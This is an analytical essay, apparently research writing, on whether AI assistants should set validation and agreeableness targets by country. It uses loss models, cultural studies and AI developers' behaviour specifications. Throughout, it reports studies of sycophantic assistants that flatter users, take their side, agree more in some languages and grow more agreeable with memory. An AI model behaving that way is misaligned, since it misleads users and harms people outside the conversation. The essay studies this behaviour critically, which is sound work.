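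In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, country accounted for 4.2–6.1% of the remaining variation in people's views of AI emotional support, so by the same reasoning country targets would remove even less. But the survey covered only seven Western countries, which probably differ less than countries worldwide. Being 65 or older lowered all three ratings more than any other characteristic did, so a developer with good enough evidence to set targets by country might have just as much reason to set them by age.

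The squared loss counts too much validation and too little as equally harmful, which may be wrong given how sycophantic replies affect people in a conflict. Suppose instead that the loss grows in proportion to the distance from each person's best level, and that each point of excess does twice as much harm as each point of shortfall. The best single target is then the level at which only a third of people get more validation than is best for them. A developer who believed this would aim for less validation than the typical user needs.

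### When an average hides opposite effects

In the model, a person slightly below the average needs slightly less validation than the average user. People may also react to the same thing in opposite ways, in which case an average can hide both reactions.

In the 2007 stress experiment by Taylor and colleagues, averaging the two cultural groups would hide opposite effects. Among students of Asian background, distress was 0.91 standard deviations higher after writing a letter asking for help than after writing about a valued group. Among European Americans, it was 0.56 standard deviations lower. With both groups weighted equally, the average difference is only +0.18, and a researcher who ignored background would conclude that the choice of task made little difference. For cortisol, the differences are +0.35 and −0.25 on the logarithmic scale, with an average of +0.05.

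The average also depends on who takes part. If only 10% of the students had been of Asian background, the same group results would have given an average difference in distress of −0.41, and the researcher would have recommended writing the letter. The sign changes when that share is about 38%. A developer who tests a new version of an assistant on its current users can make the same mistake, because an overall improvement may hide harm to a minority.

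These groups are small, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of a cultural difference. Splitting results by group can also produce false positives. A developer who compares each of 20 countries with the rest of the world can expect about one "significant" difference by chance, even if people everywhere react alike.

### Reasons to keep a single target

One reason is honesty. The rent for a room near the daughter's work doesn't depend on where she comes from. If an assistant gave accurate answers in one culture and agreeable ones in another, it would deceive people in the second, and nobody could rely on a reassuring answer without knowing which kind they were getting.

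Honesty limits what an assistant may assert, but it leaves open how warmly to speak, what to mention first and whether to offer an opinion. These choices can still mislead. If the assistant comforts the daughter but never mentions its doubt about "he never listens", she will assume that it has none. People also disagree about white lies. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, defends a strict personal code of honesty but accepts that many good people tell them more freely. A developer who allowed an assistant to tell white lies would be deciding for millions of strangers, while a cousin who tells one does so once, to someone he knows.

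Agreeable replies can also harm people outside the conversation. The father has no say in how the assistant answers his daughter, and her preference for agreement doesn't reduce the harm to him. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that an affirming AI made Americans less willing to repair their own conflicts, and that accounting for their demographics, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effect. Ordinary differences between Americans therefore seem to have given them little protection, though differences between cultures may still matter.

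Cultures disagree about what a daughter owes her father, but a single target for agreeableness doesn't have to impose one answer. An assistant can mention the father's side to every user without giving it the same weight in every family. After considering his embarrassment in front of his friend, the daughter might decide that it matters a great deal or hardly at all.

Equal treatment is another concern. Suppose two women, one from Amsterdam and one from Seoul, describe the same quarrel. The assistant tells the first that her plan to move out sounds reasonable and asks the second to think of her father. The woman in Seoul could fairly complain that the assistant took her less seriously because of where she lives, though she would probably never find out. Defenders of cultural adaptation can answer that equal treatment should mean equal help, and that the same words may help one woman more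 than the other. That answer is persuasive when only the tone differs, but much less so here, because the assistant gave the two women different verdicts.

Country targets would also encourage stereotyping. In the model, nearly half of all users lose from them even if the assistant always identifies the country correctly, and mistakes about a user's culture would add to the harm. A single target also relies on a generalisation, about the average user, and produces a higher average loss. But the model measures only how far the reply misses. A woman who is told to consider family harmony because of her surname has much more reason to feel insulted than one who gets a bland default reply. The whole 9% gain from country targets would disappear if the insult caused everyone they made worse off an extra loss a fifth as large as the average loss under the single target.

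### Reasons to abandon it

People who set a single target for agreeableness may mistake one culture's habits for neutral ones. For example, the human baseline in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* came partly from advice columns and probably reflects American norms. The researchers did not intend it as a standard for how models should behave, and they expect appropriate behavior to vary across individuals, contexts and cultures. A developer who trained an assistant to match the baseline would probably be exporting American ideas about how much support a stranger should give.

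The best single level also depends on the size of each user group. Suppose that 80% of users belong to a group whose average best level is 6, and 20% to a group whose average is 3. If harm grows with the square of the distance from a user's best level, the best single target is 5.4. That is 0.6 points from the larger group's average and 2.4 points from the smaller group's. Leaving aside differences within the groups, the target is four times as far off for each user in the minority and does them 16 times as much harm.

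Developers could reply that every default suits some people better than others, and that they can at least choose one openly and fairly. A target of 4.5 would be 1.5 points from each group's average. But the average loss over all users would rise from 1.44 to 2.25, because the target would be further from what suits most of them. The model can't be used to decide whether that trade-off is fair. A norm's origin also doesn't make it wrong. If asking about the other person's side helps people everywhere, it doesn't matter that the habit came from American advice columns.

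A uniform rule can also help some people more than others. For example, an assistant that comforts only people who express distress will not comfort an unhappy person who asks only about rents.

So far, though, there is little evidence that the same reply from an assistant benefits people in some cultures much more than in others. Chinese and American students both preferred a friend who offered comfort before advice. The person who asks only about rents could live in any country, and an assistant that offers everyone a brief word of comfort would comfort her too, without guessing her nationality. Unequal benefit is therefore a better reason to pay attention to individuals than to set agreeableness targets by country.

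### What people like and what is good for them

The best level of validation for a person could mean the level she would choose or the level that would leave her best off. These can differ, as they did in the live-chat experiment, where people preferred the affirming AI. The researchers suggest that such replies are rewarding because they support people's beliefs and self-image without requiring them to change or reflect. A developer who tailored replies to exactly what each culture likes might therefore give everyone replies that are bad for them.

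In the model, matching each reply to exactly what the person likes can be worse than using a single target for everyone. Suppose everyone likes *s* points more validation than is good for them. Tailoring then produces a loss of *s*² for each person. A single target, set at the average of what is good for people, produces an average loss equal to the variance of those levels. Tailoring is therefore better only if *s* is smaller than their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 point and people like 1.5 points too much, tailoring produces a loss of 2.25 and the single target an average loss of 1.

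Deciding what is good for people is also risky for a developer. In the live-chat experiment, less willingness to repair a relationship counted as a harm, which is reasonable for relatively minor conflicts like those it covered. But if the daughter's father had been violent, she might be better off not repairing the relationship. Even in a mild quarrel, people may disagree about how much independence to give up for peace at home, and culture could explain such disagreements.

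A better standard is what the person herself would think after learning the relevant facts and having time to consider them. A researcher could ask the daughter a month later whether the reply had served her well. This test is imperfect, because she might still be satisfied only because the assistant had persuaded her that she was right all along.

OpenAI adopted a similar standard in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should consider how a user might respond if she saw consequences she had overlooked or had a chance to think more carefully. It may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

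日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the example of a user who once asked GPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a chocolate cake. OpenAI thinks GPT should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait, and considers it wrong to place the order without comment or refuse outright.

The cake is an easy case because the user has stated both wishes, whereas the daughter has never said whether she would want anyone to slow her down. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Still, an assistant could use the same approach and ask her whether moving out by Saturday matters more than mending things with her father, then help with whichever she chose.

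### Group norms and people who reject them

Even accurate knowledge of a culture's norms may not show what its members want. In the 12-country study, most people preferred to decide for themselves but expected others to be more open to friends' advice. An assistant that learned about a culture from what its members say about one another could press advice on people who would rather decide alone.

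Norms also serve some members of a group better than others, as when daughters are expected to defer to their fathers. A woman who questions that norm may turn to an assistant because all her relatives have told her to defer, and an assistant that adapts to her culture will tell her the same thing. Asking community representatives or a majority of local users to set the target would not protect her, because people like her would be outvoted. A single target for all cultures gives her a little protection, since an assistant that ignores the local norm can't enforce it. But it could cause problems for a woman who agrees with the norm, if the assistant treated her respect for her father as something she needed to overcome.

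Cultural knowledge is more useful for understanding the situation than for predicting which side the user will take. An assistant might reasonably mention that refusing a job arranged through a friend could embarrass her father, but it shouldn't assume that she considers this a good reason to accept. Her stated wishes should count for more than any group average. Under OpenAI's new guidance on memory, 日本時事新聞 reports, GPT should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred.

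### Different rules for different parts of a reply

Much of the disagreement comes from treating agreeableness as a single quantity. A reply to the daughter can be warm, indirect and critical at once, and the arguments above apply differently to each quality.

Cultural evidence can't justify changing the factual content of a reply, but culture can affect what a behavior means. Three days of silence may be a routine way to end an argument in one family and a sign of a serious break in another. An assistant should consider such possibilities for every user. But once it has good reason to think that a belief is false, it should not leave the belief uncorrected because the user comes from a culture where people dislike correction. Developers also can't excuse the extra agreement that models show in Khmer or Burmese as cultural sensitivity.

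Moral endorsement is harder, because some people think the right answer to a family quarrel depends on the family's customs, and others think the same principles apply everywhere. On either view, circumstances matter. If the daughter had promised to take the job, or if her father had supported her on the understanding that she would, an assistant could reasonably judge her refusal differently. She can state these facts herself, so the assistant need not infer them from her nationality. Neither view supports siding with whoever is typing. One way to check for this is to give the assistant the father's account as well. If it appeals to local custom to justify the daughter's decision, it should apply the same custom when he asks.

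An assistant can also set out the considerations without giving a verdict. This avoids some of the problem, but users may still read approval into a reply that goes along with their plan. If the daughter asks for help finding a room and the assistant only lists rooms, she could reasonably conclude that it sees nothing wrong with leaving this weekend.

The case for variation is much stronger for acknowledging feelings, since comfort alone does the father little harm. If people in some cultures found comfort intrusive, that would be a good reason to offer less of it there, but the existing evidence doesn't show this. Japanese people gave less comfort than Americans but responded well to receiving it, so copying local habits could deprive them of something they would welcome. Culture may be a better guide to how people show distress. Koreans, for example, responded with more sympathy to accounts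 that mentioned physical symptoms. An assistant that knew this might respond with concern to "I've had a headache for three days" instead of just suggesting painkillers, which would be kind to users in any culture.

An assistant can also vary how direct it is, as long as the user still understands the point. Since Americans seem to mind direct wording more than Russians do, it could write "send him a message tonight" to one person and "you might consider sending him a message" to another. But if the daughter mistakes a hint for small talk, she misses the criticism. Researchers should therefore check what users understood as well as how polite they found the reply.

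Studies of Asian Americans and of students in Kyoto have conflicting results on unrequested help, so they can't support different settings for different countries. An assistant can offer help in one sentence that the user is free to ignore. For example, it can offer to help her write to her father, rather than attaching three drafts. The risk is greater if the assistant can act for her, because a message sent to her father can't be taken back. It should ask before sending one, whatever her culture.

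### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI already applies different rules to different parts of a reply. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec is meant to help models exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The edition drops most of the detailed guidance on style. According to 日本時事新聞, the August edition included instructions to be warm and to love humanity, but OpenAI now deliberately leaves much of GPT's style and personality to users' preferences.

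The rule on objectivity is stricter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but that GPT should not infer they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. So GPT can write the strongest case for moving out if the daughter asks for it, but if she only describes the quarrel, GPT should not take her side just because people like her usually want support.

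The Spec's levels of authority limit how far OpenAI can adapt these rules to a country. Nobody can change root rules during a conversation. OpenAI sets system rules, and developers can change developer-level rules. Only an explicit request can override a user-level rule, while implicit cues are enough to override a guideline. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed never to let localisation override anything above guideline level in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing this commitment are unchanged in the new edition.

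Objectivity appears to be above guideline level, because changing it requires an explicit request. If so, OpenAI could make ChatGPT warmer in Brazil than in Germany, but not readier to take a user's side there. The evidence supports roughly this division. Stereotypes could still affect tone, because the 2025 edition lets background knowledge implicitly override a guideline, and a model's background knowledge includes generalisations about nationalities.

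Warmth may also be more than a matter of style, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI was wrong to treat love of humanity as only that. If kindness is a value, an assistant should care about every user's distress and vary only how it expresses this, whereas it could drop a mere style for users who seem to prefer a cold manner. Treating kindness as a value seems safer, because readers in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria gave lower ratings overall to chatbots that dismissed people's feelings.

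OpenAI has also added a default that GPT should follow relevant social and professional norms. This may not help much in a family quarrel, because the father and daughter may have grown up with different norms and may be arguing about which ones apply. When the norms allow several reasonable approaches, GPT should briefly explain the important trade-offs if the user is likely to want to compare them. This would probably serve the daughter better than choosing a norm for her. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should also avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and should encourage users' relationships with other people where this fits their goals.

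OpenAI is wary of having its models judge what is good for society. It argues that if models used such judgments to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A similar concern applies to personal advice, because an assistant that settled millions of family quarrels by one company's view of a good daughter would have the same kind of moral influence.

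Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on character. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the company says it wants Claude to have good values, as a person can, and to be very good at its job. It wants Claude to be honest and caring as well as helpful. In its introduction to the document, Anthropic says the constitution offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. Anthropic also uses the term "performative assertions" for statements that a speaker makes openly in a role, such as devil's advocate. This is comparable to GPT's permission to argue a side on request, since in both cases the user knows she is not getting a sincere verdict.

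Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Both approaches have drawbacks in handling cultural differences. Rules make it easier to see which parts of a reply may change and who may change them, but they can't cover every family. A model that relies on judgement can respond to the details of the daughter's situation, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it had a good reason for treating a woman in Seoul differently.

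Neither document shows how an assistant behaves in practice, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Researchers could test an assistant's behavior by sending it the daughter's message many times and changing only the country she mentions. If the replies became gentler or more direct, the assistant might be adapting its manner sensibly. But a difference in country would not be enough to justify a different judgment about whether she had been fair to her father.

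## How an assistant could serve different people

The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic limit what an assistant may change for a user, but within those limits it can serve people in different ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a philosophy or a culture. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

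### Three ways to answer the daughter

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers can exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. An Overton-pluralistic assistant might tell the daughter that moving out could give her more independence, that waiting a week could make the quarrel easier to mend, and that some families would expect her to apologise first, and then let her weigh these views herself.

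This works better for opinions than for manner, because one reply can contain several opinions but can't be both blunt and gentle. If the daughter only wanted someone to know about the silence, she would get a survey of opinions instead. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Many people would agree that a daughter should do as her father says, and an assistant that leaves this view out favours independence. But including too many views creates false balance. For example, if her father had been violent, the assistant shouldn't present staying at home as one sensible option among several.

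The daughter could ask a steerable assistant to reply as a blunt friend would, or to describe the quarrel as her father's generation might see it. It is harder to serve her well if she specifies nothing and the developer picks a perspective based on her background. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe. An assistant that reflects a group's perspective also may not help its members, since it could copy their uncertainty about how to react to a friend in trouble.

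A distributional assistant would serve her worst. If half the people in her city would comfort her, 30% would suggest a plan and 20% would tell her to apologise, the assistant would tell one in five users like her, picked at random, to apologise. If she wrote again the next night, she might get a different answer.

In the squared-loss model used earlier, this randomness is costly. Suppose the assistant draws its level of validation *t* from the same distribution as people's best levels *b*, without regard to who is writing. Then:

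average of (*t* − *b*)² = 2 × variance of *b*

The best single target leaves a loss equal to the variance. An assistant that perfectly matched the population's distribution would therefore do twice as much harm as one that gave everybody the average.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional form for other tasks, such as simulating populations and testing surveys. It could also help developers plan, because a good estimate of how opinion divides in a population would let them see how many people a default reply would suit badly. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates this division by modelling several perspectives within each demographic group. Someone would still have to choose which population to model. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists users worldwide, local communities, experts and marginalised groups as candidates, and warns that copying existing opinion can reproduce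 the inequalities that shaped it.

The three forms can be used together. The daughter could steer the assistant's manner, the assistant could mention more than one view where people reasonably disagree, and the developer could use population estimates to find out which people the default serves poorly.

### Collecting a wider range of preferences

All three forms depend on knowing what different people prefer, but preference data can fail to show this even before training averages the raters' preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each: a model's ordinary answer and three replies selected to differ in values, for example traditional against secular. People disagreed widely within every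 country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This matters because raters usually choose between replies that models have written. A set of four ordinary replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time. In the paper's example, a user struggling with a loss may want a reply that draws on her faith, but if all four replies are secular, she can't show this by choosing among them. Similarly, if every reply tells the daughter that her plan is sound, no rater can show a preference for a reply that asks about her father.

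To fix this, the researchers had one model write four replies at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60% and worked better than collecting replies from all 21 models. They used the method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons and is one of the collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed. To learn about an assistant's manner, developers would need replies that differ in how much they comfort or challenge the user, as well as in values.

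In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from an existing survey of values instead. They had LLMs turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Then they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one country's pairs at a time and compared its answers with that country's scores on nine cultural dimensions. Across five countries, training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user was from reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, which could have been chance.

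People in India and Japan picked the trained model's reply over the original model's as more typical of their country's values in just over 70% of comparisons. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not reliably different from an even split. Participants judged which reply was more typical, but people may not want the typical reply when they are upset. The trained models also kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, and on average they matched countries less well than before training on humane orientation, the dimension closest to kindness. The survey includes people who believe that men have more right to a job than women, and an assistant that represented their values faithfully could give a daughter worse career advice than a son.

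Developers can also build cultural differences into the reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, using PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of their own conversations with LLMs. A global reward model correctly predicted which of two replies people preferred 58.6% of the time. Further training on each country's choices raised this to 62.1%, and the paper's best method reached 63.4%. Guessing would be right half the time, so knowing the country helps only a little.

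When Oh and colleagues trained a model only on choices that contradicted the global model, accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. People in these countries share many preferences with people elsewhere, so a model that learns only what sets them apart exaggerates their differences. The best method also concentrated on the contradictory choices but gave less weight to the most extreme disagreements.

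Training a model on a group's opinions can also change how it comforts people. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small open models on the survey answers of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and people on low incomes. They then had the models answer Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, leaving out posts that revealed the writer's background. Training on Republicans' answers made all four models validate the writers less, while training on Democrats' answers made three of the four validate them more.

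Nobody had set out to change the models' warmth. In the examples the researchers examined, the model trained on Democrats' answers was both warmer towards the writer and more critical of what the writer had done, so these models had not simply become more or less agreeable. A developer who adapts an assistant's opinions to a country should check whether the way it comforts people has also changed.

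### Learning one person's preferences

A separate reward model for each user would avoid group averages, but it would have little data to learn from. PRISM contains about 20 comparisons per person. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models trained separately for each user predicted users' choices only 50–59% of the time, depending on the underlying model. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses the lack of data by training a reward model on many users so that it can adjust to a new user from a few examples.

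General models can also predict personal preferences, but only to a degree. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. Newer models may do better. Real users could also be harder to predict than the artificial users in some popular tests. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three such tests, in which researchers construct users' preferences from qualities of a reply or from combinations of existing reward models. These artificial preferences stay the same, whereas the daughter may want comfort tonight and a list of rooms tomorrow.

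Developers also have to decide whose preferences to learn first. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method for choosing which kinds of users and which comparisons to collect feedback on when the amount of feedback is limited, according to priorities that the developer states openly. A developer could use this method to collect more feedback from people whom the current assistant serves badly.

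Limits become more important as predictions improve. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers: national or international authorities set restrictions that nobody can alter, companies add their own rules, and users adjust the assistant within those limits. For instance, a company could prevent users from changing the assistant's facts and moral verdicts but let them choose its tone. They also warn that a system with little data on a user may rely on data from similar users or guess from demographics, which puts people into categories without their consent.

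### What an assistant can go by

In a first conversation with the daughter, an assistant has her message, its language and perhaps her country. Later it may also have her stated preferences and a memory of earlier conversations.

| Signal | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Local facts, such as tenancy law, and customs that may matter in a quarrel | Most differences between people lie within countries |
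| Language | Choosing the language and polite forms of the reply | People from many cultures share a language |
| Stated preference | Knowing what the user has decided she wants | She must make the effort to state it, and it may not suit every occasion |
| Memory | Knowing the people in her life and what has helped before | Old information may mislead, and memory can make models more sycophantic |
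| Cues in the message | Judging what she wants now | They are easy to misread, especially across cultures |

An assistant should give the most weight to preferences that the user states openly. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that users give explicit signals consciously, while implicit ones, such as how a user phrases a prompt, may lead to results that she wouldn't endorse on reflection. But stating preferences takes work, and people poorly served by the defaults have to do more of it. The daughter might also choose "always be blunt" while planning her budget and regret it three days into a quarrel.

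The daughter's wording can show what she needs at the moment. Chi and colleagues gathered 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had written in both venting and advice forums. The same people used more all-or-nothing language when they vented, by 0.66 standard deviations, and more tentative language when they sought advice, by 0.34. The daughter's "he never listens" is all-or-nothing language, which suggests that she is venting. Since people's language changes with the support they want, an assistant that relied on a fixed national or personal profile would miss many of these changes.

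The cues may differ in other cultures, where someone in distress might write about headaches or ask only about rents. Improving GPT-5.6's ability to detect venting could also make it more sycophantic, because it already gives people who vent more endorsement as well as more comfort. Memory carries a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues cite three studies from 2026 in which accumulated memory of a user increased sycophancy.

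### The cost of wrong guesses

Whether an assistant should act on such signals depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose users fall into two equally large groups, and the best level of validation, on a scale centred on zero, is +*a* for one group and −*a* for the other. If the assistant aims for zero, it misses everyone's best level by *a*, so its average squared loss is *a*².

Suppose the assistant guesses each user's group and gives that group's best level, but guesses wrongly with probability *q*. There is no loss when the guess is correct, but a wrong guess misses by 2*a*, for a loss of 4*a*². The average loss is 4*qa*², which is smaller than the *a*² from treating everyone alike only if *q* is below 25%. An assistant that guesses correctly 70% of the time would therefore do more harm by adapting fully than by treating everyone alike.

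It could instead adapt part of the way, to +*ka* or −*ka*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. Its average loss is then:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *k*)²*a*² + *q*(1 + *k*)²*a*² = [1 − 2*k*(1 − 2*q*) + *k*²]*a*²

For error rates up to 50%, the loss is smallest when *k* = 1 − 2*q*, where it equals 4*q*(1 − *q*)*a*². This is never more than *a*², so scaled-down adaptation is never worse than the middle target. The table gives each loss as a multiple of *a*²:

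| Error rate | Middle target | Full adaptation | Scaled-down adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 37% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Oh and colleagues' best country models had an error rate of about 37%. The comparison is loose because those models predicted choices between two replies rather than group membership. But it suggests that an assistant whose best information about a user is their country should adapt by only about a quarter of the full distance.

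The guarantee holds only if the developer knows the error rate. Suppose the developer believes it is 10% and sets *k* to 0.8. If the true rate is 30%, the loss is exactly *a*², so adapting is no better than using the middle target. If the true rate is higher, the middle target would have been better.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 5% of one group and 35% of the other, or 20% overall. Full adaptation then gives the first group a loss of 0.2*a*² and the second a loss of 1.4*a*², which is more than the *a*² it would lose with the middle target. Scaling down by the overall rate (*k* = 0.6) gives losses of 0.28*a*² and 1.0*a*², so the second group does no better than with the middle target, while the first still benefits a great deal.

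These results depend on large misses doing much more harm than small ones. If harm grew only in proportion to distance, full adaptation would beat the middle target at any error rate below 50%. A compromise reply might then be the worst choice, since it would disappoint both the person who wanted comfort and the one who wanted a plan. For a family quarrel, the squared loss seems more realistic, because a reply that badly misjudges someone in distress can end the conversation.

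### Asking "Do you want comfort or advice?"

The assistant could ask the daughter what she wants instead of guessing. The question is quick and respectful, and her answer would carry more weight than any inference. But to answer "comfort", she has to admit that she needs comforting and ask for it, which is the plainest form of explicit support and something many people find hard. She may say "advice" instead because it sounds more sensible.

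In the model, suppose the question inconveniences the user by an amount *c* and she answers it accurately. Asking is then better than a scaled-down guess if *c* is less than 4*q*(1 − *q*)*a*². The assistant has the most reason to ask when it can't tell what she wants. When it is right 90% of the time, *c* must be less than 0.36*a*². But *c* also varies between people. Someone who worries about burdening others may find the question harder than most, although a machine may ease that worry. Her message may also reveal the least about what she wants, which would give the assistant more reason to ask her despite the awkwardness.

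A less direct reply avoids putting her on the spot. The assistant can briefly acknowledge the difficulty and offer something useful, as in "Three days of silence must be hard. I can look at rooms for Saturday, or help you write to him." She can take up either offer, say more about the silence or ignore it, and her choice is a better clue to what she wants than her first message. She also gets a little comfort without having to ask for it. This fits Feng's finding that both American and Chinese students preferred comfort before advice.

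Both offers are practical, so someone who wanted only to talk might take them as a sign that the assistant would rather move on. A third offer, "or just tell me more about what happened", would help, and choosing it sounds less like admitting a need than choosing "comfort" does. The assistant could also put the choice in its settings, where the daughter could make it on a calm day without revealing anything about a particular problem, and override it whenever she liked.

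An assistant can also challenge someone indirectly. It might ask how the job had hurt her father, or acknowledge her anger before it disagrees. Isley and colleagues found that people would rather take their own problems to someone whose criticism acknowledged the other person's view than to whoever wrote the original version. The overall pattern also held among participants who thought the person seeking advice was in the wrong, so sympathy alone doesn't explain it.

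### Personalisation and independent judgement

The assistant learns more about the daughter from every answer she gives, and it could use this information to help her or to flatter her. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested how such information affects nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had GPT-4o write 500 short descriptions of imaginary users from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality. Each model answered the same request with and without a description, and another model judged which reply showed more of a given behaviour. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

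| Behaviour | Personal advice | Moral conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Personalised replies were usually warmer in both settings. When users sought personal advice, personalisation also made the models more likely to question the user's description of the problem. In moral conflicts, where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, it did not change whether the models accepted the writer's framing or how they assigned responsibility (50.3%).

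Personalisation had the opposite effect in debates, where the models defended a position on a public question, such as whether biofuel is sustainable, and a user then agreed or disagreed with it. Personalised replies were more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons. In a follow-up with one model, adding demographic facts alone had this effect, but adding neutral text with no personal relevance did not.

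Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal information strengthens whatever role the model has taken on, so an adviser uses it to diagnose the problem and a peer in a debate uses it to find common ground. This is reasonable, but the settings also differed in other ways. In the advice test, for instance, the researchers removed the users' backstories, so the description was nearly all the model knew about the person. Questioning the daughter's account because of her supposedly disagreeable personality is also a poor kind of independence, since it relies on a label rather than on what happened with her father.

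The researchers then extended the debates to ten rounds, with one model playing both sides. Describing the opponent to the defender did not significantly change how often the defender abandoned its position. But the defender gave in more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, and also when the defender was supposed to protect a user's long-term goal against an immediate wish.

The daughter's conversation could shift in this way if she describes the quarrel, the assistant asks about her father's side, and she replies that she has lived with him for twenty years and the assistant hasn't. Personal experience would be weak evidence in a debate about biofuel, but hers is some of the best evidence about her father. The assistant should take it seriously, while noticing whether she has added a new fact or only repeated herself in more personal terms. A test that counts every change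 of position as sycophancy would not capture this distinction.

The users were imaginary and a model judged the replies, so the study shows how the models' language changed, not how people reacted. Kelley and Riedl also acknowledge that real users may hear warm, hedged replies as agreement. The daughter could then believe that the model was on her side even if its reply kept an independent view.

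### How to test a design

If a developer builds one version of an assistant for Japan and another for the United States, researchers should randomly assign people within each country to the Japanese version, the American version or a common default. Comparing user satisfaction with each version only in its own country would prove little. If the Japanese version works better in both countries, everyone should have it. Adapting to country is worthwhile only if each version works better in the country it was built for. Another group could use a version that ignores country and responds to cues in the message, to test whether country adds anything. Mexico would again be a useful third country.

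Such a study needs about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions in one country. To detect that the difference is 0.2 standard deviations larger in one country than in another, it needs about 785 people per version in each country, or 3,140 in all. Researchers should also have bilingual raters check what each version does in each language, since a model may agree more readily in one language than in another.

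Chi and colleagues found that lay raters often miss endorsement, so ratings alone would be a poor guide to success. Researchers could measure distress before and after the conversation, ask participants to explain in their own words how the assistant assessed their plan, and find out weeks later what they did. Trained coders could check the assistant's replies for endorsement.

The researchers should report these results separately. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a single average would have made 9 of 52 trained models look unchanged, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation. An assistant that became both warmer and less willing to correct people could also look unchanged if the two changes cancelled out in the average.

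People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Japanese participants tend to rate every assistant a point lower than Americans do, random assignment within each country solves the problem, because the habit affects all versions equally. Random assignment doesn't help if Japanese participants keep to the middle of the scale, so that an improvement an American marks as one point appears as half a point. To detect this, researchers can have everyone rate the same few sample replies and compare how far apart each country's participants place them. This works only if both groups see the same difference in quality between the samples. Records of behavior, such as whether people sent the message, depend less on these habits.

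A good test would also include people outside the conversation. Contacting the daughter's father would reveal that she had discussed him, so researchers would need to recruit pairs, such as parents and adult children who both agree to take part. One person in each pair would use a randomly assigned version of the assistant for several weeks. The other, without knowing which version it was, would report how often the two talked, how their quarrels ended and whether they felt the user treated them fairly. Families on the worst terms would rarely volunteer, so the study could miss harm to them. Friends and relatives like the cousin could also report whether the user still came to them when something went wrong.
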